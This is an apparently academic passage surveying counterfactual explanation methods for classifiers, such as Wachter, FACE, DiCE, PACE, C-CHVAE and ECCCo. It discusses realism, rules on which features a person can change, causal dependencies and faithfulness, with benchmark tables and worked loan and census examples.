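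The Wachter method scored best on the plausibility measure for the vibration data, and it preserved the correlation between neighbouring points better than IMFACT did. The evidence against it is one plotted signal from each of the two datasets. In both plots, its counterfactual departs visibly from the original, while those of the other three methods follow the original's shape. Two plots are weak evidence, but the plausibility measure can't settle the matter either, because it only checks whether points are within range. Shuffling the points of a real vibration recording would leave nearly all of them within range but remove the frequencies that reveal a fault.

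IMFACT avoids changing individual points. It first finds the training signal of the wanted class that is nearest to the original. It then splits both signals into components, ordered from the fastest oscillation to the slowest, plus a remaining trend. The method replaces the original's components with the neighbour's, one at a time, and stops as soon as the classifier changes its decision. After some set S of replacements, the signal is

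x′ = (sum of the original's components not in S) + (sum of the neighbour's components in S) + (the original's trend)

Every component comes from a real recording, but adding components from two recordings might not give a signal that any machine would produce. Schlegel and colleagues also warn that the fifth component of one signal may not describe the same physical process as the fifth component of another.

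### Keeping the search near real examples

Other methods use a model of the data to keep the search realistic. The simplest addition is a feasibility term based on an autoencoder. If AE(x′) is the autoencoder's reproduction of x′, the term is

γ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖²

where γ (gamma) sets its weight. An autoencoder has to squeeze its input through a narrow layer, so it learns to reproduce the patterns that are common in its training data. It should reproduce random specks badly, and the term makes them expensive.

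The contrastive explanations method (CEM) uses a penalty of this kind, but in Shao and Kersting's test its digits were still noisy and only slightly more probable than the Wachter method's. One reason may be that the search minimizes the sum of this penalty and other terms, so a somewhat noisy digit can still have the lowest total if it changes the class while keeping the other terms small.

An autoencoder can also reproduce some inputs well that are far from all the data. Suppose income and years in the job tend to rise together among the bank's applicants, and a linear autoencoder keeps only one number for each person. It then gives each person the same standardised value for both features. The applicant required by the flat loan score, with an income of £220,000 and 61 years in the job, has standardised values of 14.4 and 10.8. The autoencoder returns 12.6 for both. Its errors are the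 same size for a new employee who earns £67,500, so the penalty is the same for this quite ordinary person as for the impossible one.

A prototype gives the search somewhere to go. The prototype p is the average of some training examples of the wanted class, usually after an encoder E has turned them into a shorter list of numbers, and the added term is

θ‖E(x′) − p‖²

The loan example shows the effect if E leaves the features unchanged. Suppose the average approved applicant earns £45,000 and has been in the job for 15 years, and the search requires a score of at least 0. Without the term, our applicant needs £40,000 and seven years in the job, which is 2 standard deviations away. With θ = 1, she needs about £36,100 and nine years, which is 2.07 standard deviations away. With θ = 4, she needs £40,000 and just over 12 years, which is 2.75 standard deviations away. The bank would have lent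 to her at that income five years earlier, and the extra wait only makes her look more like its other borrowers.

A third approach moves the search itself into a generative model. A variational autoencoder has an encoder I, which turns an input into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder G, which turns such a list back into a realistic input. The possible values of z form the latent space. REVISE, from 2019, searches there with gradients. In the terms of the 2017 objective, it minimises

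λ(f(G(z)) − y′)² + d(x, G(z))

over z instead of over x′. Individual pixels can no longer move separately, because every candidate has to come out of the decoder.

C-CHVAE, from 2020, looks for the smallest shift in the latent space that changes the decision h:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to h(G(I(x_f) + δ), x_p) ≠ h(x_f, x_p)

Here x_p contains protected features, which stay fixed, and x_f contains the rest. The method does not need the classifier's gradient. It samples points around the encoded input and widens the search until one of them changes the decision.

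A small shift in the latent space can produce a large change in the input. If the decoder can stretch distances by a factor of up to L, a shift of length r can change the output by as much as L × r. The decoder also reproduces the original imperfectly, so the input changes a little even when δ is zero. If the original is very close to the decision boundary, this reconstruction error alone could flip the decision and be mistaken for an explanation.

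Even with this restriction, the search still resembles an attack. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that C-CHVAE without protected features solves the same problem as an attack that searches for "natural" adversarial examples. For neural networks, the two methods' changes had rank correlations of 1.00 on COMPAS and 0.98 on the census data, which is unsurprising because they used the same encoder and decoder. C-CHVAE's correlation with DeepFool was only about 0.64, which suggests that the latent space leads the search to change different features.

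### Climbing towards denser data

Shao and Kersting separate the two goals. Their first step changes the class and their second makes the result more realistic:

u = x + ε₁ × gradient of [log S(x | y′) − log S(x | y)]

x′ = u + ε₂ × gradient of S(u)

S is the density under the sum-product network, y is the current class, and y′ is the target class. Two gradient steps took 27 seconds on the digits, while the Wachter method took 181.

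Taken literally, the second step would do nothing, because the density of a digit is around e^−725, which has more than 300 zeros after the decimal point, and its gradient is similarly tiny. The experiments presumably used the gradient of the log density. The second step also doesn't ensure that the image stays in the new class, and moving towards denser data can lead back to the digit where the search began. That may be why the method succeeded for only 71% of the digits.

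### A path through people who exist

FACE asks for more than a realistic destination. Poyiadzi and colleagues want each stage on the way there to be realistic too. They treat every training example as a point in a network of possible moves and connect two points if they are close enough. A move from example i to example j costs

w_ij = −log p((x_i + x_j)/2) × ‖x_i − x_j‖

where p is the estimated density halfway between them. FACE then uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, to reach an example that the model places in the wanted class with enough confidence.

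Suppose a direct move of length 2 crosses a gap where the density is 0.01. It costs 4.6 × 2 = 9.2. A detour of two moves, each 1.5 long, through places with a density of 0.3 costs 1.2 × 1.5 twice, or 3.6. FACE takes the detour, although it is half as long again. (The density estimate must not exceed 1, because the cost would then be negative and Dijkstra's algorithm might return the wrong route.)

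On MNIST, Poyiadzi and colleagues used FACE to turn zeros into eights. The path runs through a series of real handwritten zeros, each slightly different from the last, and ends at a real handwritten eight, so none of the images is speckled.

The results depend heavily on which moves FACE allows. On the artificial data, one version found no counterfactual when each point had two neighbours within a distance of 0.25. With four neighbours within 0.35, it found what Poyiadzi and colleagues call a good counterfactual, and with ten within 0.80 it found a bad one. The last setting permits long jumps, so the path can cross the empty regions FACE is meant to avoid.

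FACE also needs the training data when it produces an explanation, and the explanation is somebody's record, which a bank may not be allowed to show to another customer. In Shao and Kersting's comparison, FACE searched only the first 1,000 training examples to save time. On the census data, it still took 1,722 seconds and succeeded for only half the people, probably in part because the sample was so small.

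### What realism costs

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, measured how much realistic counterfactuals can differ from the original images. They took brain scans and photographs of skin lesions that a classifier had classified as healthy and looked for changes that would make it classify them as diseased. One method they compared uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which learns to produce images that another network can't distinguish from real ones.

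The study set a generous limit on how far a counterfactual could be from its original, the 99th percentile of distances between pairs of images in the dataset. On the brain scans, none of the GAN's counterfactuals were within that limit by either L1 or Euclidean distance. Most of them changed the classifier's decision, but when two scans differ in almost everything, a doctor can't tell which difference mattered.

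The GAN's counterfactuals also resembled each other much more than the original images did. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the GAN had learned a shortcut, turning every scan into nearly the same diseased one. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, showed a similar tendency on the skin photographs but not on the brain scans.

Shao and Kersting's figures show a milder form of this. Their digits had a log density of −725.1, compared with −733.7 for FACE's real images, so a typical one had more than 5,000 times the density of a typical real digit. They describe their digits as smooth and clean. Real handwriting has quirks, and a method that seeks higher density removes them. Such a method could also direct an applicant with an unusual career towards a conventional one, even if the model would have approved her after a small change to her existing career.

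The results also depend on the quality of the generative model. Glacier, which searches the latent space of an autoencoder, produced by far the closest counterfactuals on the vibration data. But on the wing-beat data it succeeded for only 36% of the signals, and four fifths of the points in its counterfactuals were out of range.

Kelly and colleagues' deeper objection is that generative methods explain one black box with another. A dark patch in a counterfactual scan may be there because the classifier responds to it or because the generator usually produces one. Their method has no generator. It finds the most similar scan that the classifier labelled diseased, identifies the pixels responsible for that decision, and moves a small patch of the healthy scan towards their values. On the brain scans, its better version changed the decision in 85% of cases within a tight limit on visible difference.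 On the skin photographs, the generative methods succeeded more often once the limit was looser.

Kelly and colleagues don't require the result to look like a real disease. They want to know what the classifier will label as disease, and if a small meaningless patch makes it detect a tumour, the hospital should find out. A generator that allows only realistic images would hide this. Others see such a patch as a reason to retrain the model. Someone who wants advice needs realistic changes, because she can't both rent her home and live in it for free. So whether to add a realism term depends on who will use the explanation, and a developer checking a model may want to run the search with and without one.

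## Census income data: when a person cannot make the change

A counterfactual can describe an ordinary person whom the applicant could never become. Mothilal and colleagues give an example from the Adult dataset, which comes from 1994 US census records. Their model predicts that a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school diploma, who works 45 hours a week in a service job, earns no more than $50,000 a year. DiCE returned four counterfactuals for her. A dash means no change.

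| | Hours | Education | Work | Age | Marital status | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | High school | Service, private employer | 22 | Single | Female |
| A | – | Master's | – | 65 | Married | Male |
| B | – | Doctorate | Self-employed | 34 | – | – |
| C | 33 | – | White-collar | 47 | Married | – |
| D | 57 | Professional school | – | – | Married | – |

Only B looks like something she could plan to do, since twelve years is long enough to earn a doctorate. A would require her to become a 65-year-old man, C amounts to waiting 25 years, and D gives her a professional degree while she is still 22. Every value in the table is common in the data, so a cap on each feature would not have excluded any of them.

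Rules about what a person can change usually take one of a few forms. A fixed feature such as race must keep its value, so x′_k = x_k. A one-way feature such as age can only rise, so x′_k ≥ x_k. A step limit, |x′_k − x_k| ≤ B_k, stops the search from adding 40 hours to someone's working week. A dependency links two features, so that if education rises, age must rise by at least the length of the course. A bounded search can handle the first three as ranges, but not a dependency, because the permitted ages depend on the counterfactual's education level.

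### How often the search changes age, sex or race

In the CARLA benchmark, Pawelczyk and colleagues counted the changes each counterfactual made to features listed as fixed, which for Adult were age, sex and race. The Wachter method changed an average of 0.83 of these three features per counterfactual with a neural network and 0.94 with logistic regression.

Each figure is the average number of rules broken, out of three, so 0.83 doesn't mean that 83% of the counterfactuals broke a rule. On the benchmark's credit data, only age was fixed, so the figures there can be read as percentages. The method changed the person's age in 71% of cases with the network and 83% with logistic regression. The count also ignores the size and direction of a change, so getting two years older counts the same as getting 20 years younger, even though only getting younger is impossible.

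CARLA's version of the Wachter method has no option to hold a feature fixed, so the counts show what the search does when it can change any feature. A developer could bring them to zero by leaving those three features out of the gradient step. The results for the methods designed for realism are more surprising. The last column gives one measure of plausibility, the share of a counterfactual's five nearest data points that the network also puts in the wanted class.

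| Method (Adult) | Fixed features changed, network | Fixed features changed, logistic regression | Neighbours in wanted class, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter method | 0.83 | 0.94 | 23% |
| DiCE | 0.17 | 0.23 | 71% |
| Growing Spheres | 0.09 | 0.10 | 30% |
| FACE | 1.45 | 1.44 | 65% |
| REVISE | 1.33 | 1.23 | 20% |
| CLUE | 1.28 | 1.33 | 82% |

FACE returns real people, and CLUE searches a latent space for inputs about which the classifier is confident. Both did far better than the Wachter method on plausibility and worse on fixed features. With FACE the reason is simple. Another real person nearly always has a different age, and often a different sex or race as well. (CARLA lists DiCE and Growing Spheres as able to hold features fixed, so it's unclear why their counts aren't zero.)

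### Writing the rules down first

*PACE* (Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues, 2026) searches only among permitted changes. Of the five features it uses from the Adult dataset, age and sex are fixed. Education can move one level up or down, occupation can move only along a list of plausible career changes, and weekly hours can change by five or ten. For example, a clerk with a high-school diploma may move into sales or management, gain some college education, and work five or ten more hours a week.

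PACE writes these rules in answer set programming, a logic language whose solver lists every combination that satisfies the rules. PACE tries changes to one feature first, then to two or more, and passes each candidate to the model until one flips the prediction. The model is a small neural network with 82% accuracy.

The study compared PACE with five other methods on 1,000 people. Iakovets and colleagues wrote simplified versions of three of them, including the Wachter method, and used the official software for DiCE. VCNet, like C-CHVAE, generates counterfactuals with a variational autoencoder. The last column is the product of the other two, which is the share of people who got a counterfactual that was both valid and permitted.

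| Method | Predictions flipped | Flips within the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 24.0% | 100% | 24.0% |
| Wachter-style | 13.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| VCNet-style | 32.5% | 45.2% | 14.6% |
| C-CHVAE-style | 53.1% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| DiCE | 74.2% | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Random search | 77.8% | 2.7% | 2.1% |

So the Wachter-style search flipped 131 predictions, and about one of those 131 counterfactuals obeyed the rules.

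The 13.1% success rate probably makes the method look worse than it is. Random search flipped 77.8% of predictions, so a change that worked existed for most people, and a search that finds one for only 13.1% has mostly stalled. CARLA's version succeeded for half the people in Adult, though with a different network and more features. The rules may also penalize any search over continuous values. They allow weekly hours to change only by exactly five or ten, so if the study applied them literally, it counted advice to work seven more hours as a violation.

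PACE's own 100% is guaranteed by its design. To measure the logic solver's contribution, Iakovets and colleagues ran a second test on 200 people, in which every method had to stay within the rules. PACE and a random search among the permitted changes each flipped 29.5% of predictions and changed the same number of features on average, but PACE took slightly longer. The whole improvement therefore came from the rules rather than the solver.

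A third method in that test proposed changes without checking the rules, then discarded those that broke them. It flipped only 22.0%, because just 10.8% of its 500 proposals per person were permitted. Mothilal and colleagues suggest such a filter for DiCE, to remove counterfactuals in which someone gains a degree but gets younger. A filter is easy to add to existing software, but it wastes most of the search when few candidates can pass.

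The solver starts to matter when there are more combinations to search. Iakovets and colleagues relaxed the rules to let people move two levels of education or two career steps at once, then three, up to six. The average number of permitted combinations rose from 57 to 925.

| Steps allowed | Permitted combinations | Flipped by exhaustive search | Flipped by 80 random tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
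| 2 | 185 | 41.3% | 38.4% |
| 3 | 330 | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| 4 | 503 | 60.7% | 54.5% |
| 5 | 703 | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 6 | 925 | 82.7% | 76.0% |

Trying every option instead of 80 random ones raised validity by at most ten percentage points, while changing the rules made a difference of almost 59 points. The low validity of 24% was therefore mostly due to how few changes the original rules allowed.

The last row is not an improvement, however, because it moves the person six steps up from a high-school diploma to a professional degree while keeping their age fixed. Even the strictest version has this problem on a smaller scale, since it can change a bachelor's degree to a master's without allowing any time to earn it.

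The list of career changes is also debatable. It splits the occupations into unconnected groups. Cleaners can move into other service work or private household service, and from there only back again, so a cleaner can never reach a clerical job. The rules do allow someone with a master's degree to go back to a bachelor's. That may be deliberate, because the study counts a flip in either direction, so some of its counterfactuals may move a person from high income to low. A counterfactual that follows the rules is only as realistic as the rules themselves, which a few researchers wrote by hand.

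The rules had the unplanned benefit of keeping counterfactuals closer to the training data. PACE's counterfactuals lay at an average distance of 0.354 from their five nearest training examples, compared with 0.944 for unrestricted search. This is expected because a small change to a real person's data usually produces a result close to the data of other real people.

### Rules as penalties

Most gradient methods mix hard rules with penalties. DiCE searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to c_k at once by minimising

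(1/k) × sum of yloss(f(c_i), y) + (λ₁/k) × sum of dist(c_i, x) − λ₂ × diversity

where yloss is the hinge loss and the diversity term grows as the counterfactuals get further apart. Mothilal and colleagues use λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1. Their λ₁ weights the distance, so it corresponds to λ = 2 in the 2017 notation. Everything in this formula is negotiable: the search will accept more distance for more diversity. The user's restrictions are not. DiCE keeps each feature within its permitted range and treats any feature that the user hasn't released as a constant.

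Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, extend this loss with two terms, one for the number of changed features and one for the distance to the nearest real examples. They also add a list of features to hold fixed and a direction for one-way features, so a user can specify that age may only increase. GradCFA applies these restrictions after every gradient step. (Taken literally, the term for the number of changed features gives gradient descent nothing to work with. A count stays constant until a feature crosses the threshold for "changed", so its slope is zero almost everywhere.)

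On 690 credit card applications, GradCFA's counterfactuals were closer to real examples than the Wachter method's (0.37 against 0.56, where lower is better). But they were also five times further from the applicant, and they changed 18% of the features instead of 10%. Some of that distance comes from factors other than realism. GradCFA also aims for variety, and its counterfactuals went further into the approved region, with the model giving them a 78% probability of the wanted class, against 56% for the Wachter method's. The comparison doesn't test the one-way rules.

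Dependencies are harder to enforce during a gradient search, and FCx turns them into penalties. Markou and colleagues train a variational autoencoder to produce counterfactuals directly. FCx copies fixed features such as race back from the original, which is a hard rule. For age it adds the penalty

max(0, age − age′)

which is zero if the person stays the same age or gets older and grows with every year lost. A second version of FCx also penalises a higher level of education without a higher age.

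Markou and colleagues call these constraints "hard" because they come from expert knowledge, and they claim in their abstract to guarantee feasibility. But on Adult, FCx obeyed the age rule in only 74.9% of cases, and the second version obeyed the rule on age and education in 82.9%. Every FCx counterfactual was valid, meaning it changed the decision, but about a quarter did so by making the person younger. The best of the other methods compared obeyed the age rule in 65.4% of cases. A developer who only needs the age rule can do better by adding one line of code that resets any lower age to the original, then checking that the counterfactual still changes the decision.

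The rule on age and education also has a gap, because it applies only when a person's education rises or stays the same. A counterfactual in which someone loses a degree and becomes ten years younger therefore passes. This probably explains why C-CHVAE scored slightly higher on the combined rule (49.0%) than on the age rule alone (48.0%).

### Why a rising λ defeats a penalty

The trouble with penalties comes from the 2017 procedure, which raises λ until the decision changes. With a penalty weight γ, the search minimises

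λ × (squared gap to the target) + distance + γ × violation

However large γ is, it's a fixed number, and λ keeps growing.

Suppose a bank's score gives income a flat weight of 0.08 and age a weight of −1, with both measured in standard deviations. A 62-year-old man is 2 points short. His income can rise by at most three standard deviations, which would add 0.24 points. The remaining 1.76 points can come only from making him younger, by about 23 years if one standard deviation of age is 13 years. With an L1 distance, the penalty for that change is γ per standard deviation.

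Lowering his age slightly reduces the first term at a rate of 2λ × 1.76 and raises the other terms at a rate of 1 + γ. With γ = 100, the search leaves his age unchanged until λ reaches about 29. At λ = 1,000, it makes him 22 years younger. Raising γ to 1,000 only moves the threshold to λ = 284. A hard rule blocks forbidden changes at every value of λ. The search then stops at the income limit with the man still refused, and the software can report that it found no counterfactual.

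A penalty works better when a permitted counterfactual exists. Without the limit on income, the man could also close the gap with a raise of 25 standard deviations, at a distance of 25. Making him younger by two standard deviations costs 2(1 + γ). With γ = 10 that is 22, so the search still lowers his age, but with γ = 100 it is 202, and the search chooses the raise for any λ, however large. So the whole penalty, γ times the violation, has to exceed the extra distance that obeying the rule requires, and nobody knows that distance before the search. (The raise would be £312,500, so obeying the age rule is no protection against an absurd answer.)

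DiCE, GradCFA and FCx keep their weights constant, which prevents λ from growing without limit. The search can still break a rule if doing so improves the other terms in the loss enough, and FCx's results look like the outcome of that trade-off. Penalties are a poor way to rule out impossible changes, such as becoming younger, but they do have an advantage for rules that people regard as preferences. Someone who would rather not move house might still do it for a large enough benefit, and a penalty can express that.

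### Rules that come from the data

Writing rules by hand takes work, and some are easily forgotten. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) takes most of its rules from the data. A denial constraint is a database rule that forbids a combination of values, such as a doctorate held by someone under 17. It can also compare two records. In a table of New York property, for example, no flat may have more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another flat but a smaller area. Software can find such rules by looking for combinations that never occur in a table.

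For Adult, the study used six rules, some drawn from the data and some written by hand. Every counterfactual from DiCE broke at least one, and the average one broke 4.2. On three other datasets, 55.9%, 97.1% and 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals broke a rule. C-CHVAE and CEM model the data, but all their counterfactuals for Adult also broke at least one rule. This suggests that a latent space that captures typical data can still miss these rules. These figures come from ten people per dataset, with ten runs each, but a 100% rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

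Asael and colleagues leave the search unchanged and repair the counterfactuals it produces. DiCE proposes a changed record, and a solver finds the closest record that obeys every rule and keeps the fixed features the same. If the model gives this repaired record the wanted decision, it is accepted as a counterfactual; otherwise, DiCE starts again from it. On Adult, with age, sex and race fixed, the method increased the distance from the original record by less than 10% and took about ten times as long as DiCE alone. The distance rose by up to 31% on a second, larger set of census records, but fell by more than a third on the property data, where DiCE alone had made larger changes than necessary.

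Another experiment suggests that repaired records can obey rules about changes without moving further from the originals. Asael and colleagues gave the solver a table of penalties for changes of category, in which going from farming to a profession has a high penalty and going from widowed to never married is impossible. The repaired records became far easier to reach by this measure, with the average penalty falling from 96.5 to 5.7, while their ordinary distance stayed at 5.21. Many records must have been equally close, and the ordinary distance did not distinguish the sensible ones from the rest.

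Rules from data can be too strict. In the paper's example, the model values a one-bedroom Manhattan flat of 679 square feet at under $1 million. DiCE's counterfactual enlarges it to 1,750 square feet. The size rule forbids this because no flat with one bedroom and one bathroom may exceed 704 square feet, the size of a Brooklyn flat with three bedrooms and two bathrooms. Another round of the method produces a flat of 1,568 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. This obeys the rules, but DiCE's flat seems more normal.

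Asael and colleagues argue that an overly specific rule does no harm beyond narrowing the choice. That is true if the aim is never to return an impossible record, but such a rule can leave an applicant with a longer route than necessary, or none. The study doesn't report how many real people outside the original table break the same rules, which would be a useful check.

### Proving that no permitted change exists

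When a search limited to permitted changes finds no counterfactual, the person needs to know whether one exists. PACE can answer this by trying every permitted combination. Ustun and colleagues had already shown how to answer it for linear models without an exhaustive search.

The user lists the permitted changes a_j1, a_j2 and so on for each feature j, with a cost c_jk for each. An integer-programming solver then chooses among them:

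minimise the sum of c_jk × v_jk

subject to: sum over j of w_j × a_j ≥ m

a_j = sum over k of a_jk × v_jk

u_j + sum over k of v_jk = 1, with every u_j and v_jk either 0 or 1

The switch v_jk is 1 if feature j makes its k-th permitted change, and u_j is 1 if the feature stays as it is. The last line requires exactly one of these variables to be 1 for each feature. The first condition requires the changes to close the score gap m. Fixed features have no switches, and a degree that a person can gain but not lose has only one. The user can add further rules in one line each. For example, requiring the sum of (1 − u_j) over a group to be at most 1 lets at most one feature in that group change.

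In the experiments of Ustun and colleagues, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to return either the cheapest permitted change or a proof that there was none. They contrast this with the Wachter method, which may suggest changing a fixed feature. If it does, one can't conclude that the person has no permitted option, because the search wasn't looking for one. (They also write that the method only considers changes observed in the training data. This seems to be a mistake, since it searches all possible values.)

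Even the most accurate possible model can leave some people with no way to be approved. Ustun and colleagues give an example with yes-or-no features in which each "yes" raises the chance of repayment. Suppose there are three features and the chance passes 50% only with three yeses. The best possible classifier approves exactly the people who have all three. If people can't change one of the features, everyone with a "no" there is permanently refused. Better data or a better optimiser wouldn't help them, but a bank that ran the test before using the model could at least decide whether to accept these refusals.

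The proof covers only the changes on the user's list. If the list leaves out a change that people do make, the solver will wrongly report that they cannot change the outcome. A correct list is harder to write when changing one feature also changes another. *Prediction without Preclusion* gives the example of someone who builds up two years of account history and is then two years older. The paper calls this a downstream effect, and it can alter a feature the person cannot choose. If the model counts age against the applicant, the two extra years might cancel the benefit of the longer history.

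### When changing one thing changes another

Treating features as independent has limits when changing one affects others, but Wachter and colleagues defended it for checking a file for errors. Suppose the bank would approve the loan applicant from the earlier sections at an income of £51,250, with one year in her job. If she earns £52,000 but the bank has recorded £20,000, a clerk can correct her income without changing her years in the job, and she gets the loan.

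If she really earns £20,000, she has to raise her income to £51,250. The most likely way to do that is to change employers, which resets her years in the job to zero. Her score is then −0.12, and the bank refuses her until she has been in the new job for a year.

Pawelczyk and colleagues say that methods that assume features are independent make changes look easier than they are. This happens in her case, but the assumption can also make a change look harder than it is. Suppose each extra year with her present employer brings a raise of £1,250. After ten more years she has eleven years in the job and earns £32,500, which is exactly enough. A search that treats the features as independent would calculate that waiting alone takes almost 17 years.

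Now suppose pay and years in the job are correlated among the bank's applicants only because well-paid people are less likely to leave. Then waiting brings her no raises, so after ten years she still earns £20,000 and her predicted chance of repaying is 31%. The bank's table of past applicants could look the same in both cases, so a method that keeps counterfactuals close to the data would give her the same advice in each, and the advice would fail in one of them.

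This is the main point of the 2021 reply by Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera. They argued that advice should recommend actions, and that an action's effects must be worked out before computing the model's decision. In the example, the search would choose a number of years, add the raises those years cause, and then compute the score. If the causal model is correct, this finds the least demanding action that works. Divyat Mahajan, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma made a similar argument in 2019 and built causal rules, such as the rule that age can only increase, into a variational autoencoder.

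In practice, hardly anyone has the true causal model, so Pawelczyk and colleagues left methods that need it out of CARLA. They add that these methods cannot guarantee the easiest action if the model is wrong, as it probably will be in complex settings. Wachter and colleagues had a similar worry. Both sides therefore agree about the obstacle, but they disagree about whether advice is worth giving without the true causal model.

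Some recent methods try to learn the structure from data. FCx uses the PC algorithm, which tests which features are independent when others are held constant and draws arrows between the rest where it can. The FCx loss then rewards covariance between features that an arrow connects and penalises covariance between all other pairs. As written, the loss would wrongly penalise two features that vary together only because a third affects both. It would also penalise a negative effect between features that an arrow connects. In tests on Adult, adding the covariance term raised compliance with the age and education rule from 80.8% to 82.9%.

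*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) makes a weaker claim about such a graph. Its method also learns dependencies from data or takes them from an expert, and penalises counterfactuals that break them. But it treats the dependencies as rules about which combinations are plausible, without claiming that they are causal. Such rules can exclude a pregnant man, but they can't show whether staying in her job will raise the loan applicant's pay.

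Much useful advice needs only a little causal knowledge, most of it uncontroversial: people get older, degrees take years, and a new job starts at zero years of service. A developer can write these facts as hard rules without a full causal model. Such rules don't cover whether staying with her employer for ten years would earn her £12,500, and the employer's pay scale is a better source for that than the bank's data.

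## Synthetic data and digits again: when the model itself accepts unrealistic inputs

A search that returns only realistic inputs can miss unrealistic ones that the model accepts, such as a meaningless patch that makes a classifier detect a tumour. Some researchers therefore treat an unrealistic counterfactual as a finding about the model.

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on MNIST that classified more than 90% of test digits correctly, then searched for ways to turn a 9 into a 7. The Wachter method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A 2021 method by Lisa Schut and colleagues, which changes the input until the model is confident, returned an image that looks like an adversarial attack. REVISE, which searches the latent space of an autoencoder,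 returned a much more convincing 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7.

Since all three counterfactuals are valid, we can't use validity to decide which explains the network best. The REVISE image suggests that the network recognises a 7 roughly as people do, while the Wachter image shows that it also classifies as a 7 an image that people would call a 9. In the doctoral thesis *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) warns that using an autoencoder, as REVISE does, can "whitewash" an untrustworthy model. The autoencoder has learned what digits look like, but the reader credits the classifier with that knowledge.

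### Agreement with the data or with the model

Plausibility measures how well a counterfactual fits p(x | y′), the real distribution of inputs in the wanted class. Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if it could have come from p_θ(x | y′), the distribution a model with weights θ has learned for that class.

A classifier doesn't normally define a distribution over inputs, so they derive one from its logits, the raw per-class scores that it turns into probabilities. The energy of an input is minus its logit for the wanted class, and p_θ(x | y′) is proportional to e^(−energy). An input with low energy is therefore typical of the class under the model's distribution.

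Take synthetic data with two features. Real examples of the wanted class cluster around (1, 1) and the others around (−1, −1), both with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Compare two models:

- Model A gives each class a logit of minus half the squared distance to the centre of its cluster.
- Model B gives the wanted class a logit of x₁ + x₂ and the other class −(x₁ + x₂).

For a search that starts at (−1, −1), the nearest boundary point is (0, 0), and a counterfactual near (1, 1) would be plausible. That counterfactual would also be faithful to model A, because model A's energy is lowest at (1, 1). Model B's energy keeps falling as both features grow, so if each feature can range from −10 to 10, a typical input under model B's distribution is around (9, 9), where there are no data.

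However, the two models make the same predictions. In both, the wanted logit exceeds the other by 2(x₁ + x₂), and the probabilities depend only on that difference. So p_θ(x | y′) depends on something that has no effect on any decision. Ordinary training optimizes predictions and doesn't push the network's energies to match the data. A joint energy model is trained both to classify and to give real examples a lower energy than samples generated from the model itself. "What the model has learned about the data" therefore has a clear meaning for a joint energy model, while for an ordinary classifier it partly reflects how the network happens to be built.

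### Adding energy to the search

The method that Altmeyer and colleagues propose, ECCCo, adds two terms to the gradient search. It minimises

classification loss + λ₁ × distance + λ₂ × energy + λ₃ × uncertainty

Here λ₁ weights the distance, so it corresponds to a λ of 1/λ₁ in the 2017 notation.

The energy term moves the counterfactual towards inputs that are typical under the model, but can move it much too far. Under model B with an L1 distance, raising either feature by one unit adds λ₁ to the sum and subtracts λ₂. If λ₂ is larger than λ₁, the sum keeps falling as the feature rises, so the search has no stopping point. Altmeyer and colleagues found that the method sometimes overshoots unless they regularise it.

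The uncertainty term uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single predicted label with a set of plausible labels. The method first uses held-out data to measure how much probability the model usually gives the true label. If, for example, the model gives it at least 0.2 in 90% of cases, the set for a new input contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. The set contains both labels near the decision boundary and only one further away. The term penalises larger sets, using a smooth version of set size that has a gradient.

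The uncertainty term moves the search away from the boundary, but it doesn't rule out implausible inputs, because the model may still assign a probability of 99.9% to an input far from all the data. Altmeyer and colleagues show this on a joint energy model trained on two synthetic classes. The Wachter method stopped near its starting point. With the uncertainty term alone, the search left the uncertain region but still ended at an implausible input. With the energy term, it ended among the real examples.

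### How faithful the results were

The study measures faithfulness by generating inputs from the model. Each input starts as a random point and moves 500 steps toward lower energy, with a little random noise added at each step. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to these generated inputs, and implausibility is its average distance to real examples of the wanted class. The image experiments use a measure of structural difference instead of Euclidean distance.

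By both averages, points near the middle of a cluster count as the most plausible. In the two-cluster example, the centre of one cluster, (1, 1), is on average 1.25 away from the real examples in its class, while a randomly chosen real example is on average 1.77 away from the others. A typical real input therefore counts as less plausible than the centre.

The sampling also favours ECCCo. For the step size used, the noise should in theory be about 140 times stronger than the noise the study added. Weaker noise is common practice because it makes sampling faster, but it keeps the samples close to points of low energy, and ECCCo's energy term moves the search towards those same points. Altmeyer acknowledges that the method is biased towards this measure by construction, but replies that the same is true of methods that minimise distance and are then judged on it.

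The table gives some of the results, and lower values are better throughout. "Credit" is Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about financial distress. In the first four rows, the ordinary and joint energy models are ensembles of several networks.

| Data and model | Unfaithfulness: Wachter | ECCCo | REVISE | Implausibility: Wachter | ECCCo | REVISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, ordinary | 4.04 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 1.13 | 1.94 | 0.58 |
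| California housing, joint energy | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Credit, ordinary | 4.10 | 3.84 | 4.09 | 0.95 | 2.13 | 0.63 |
| Credit, joint energy | 1.31 | 1.20 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Digits, ordinary | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.344 | 0.420 | 0.301 |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.249 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.335 | 0.387 | 0.301 |

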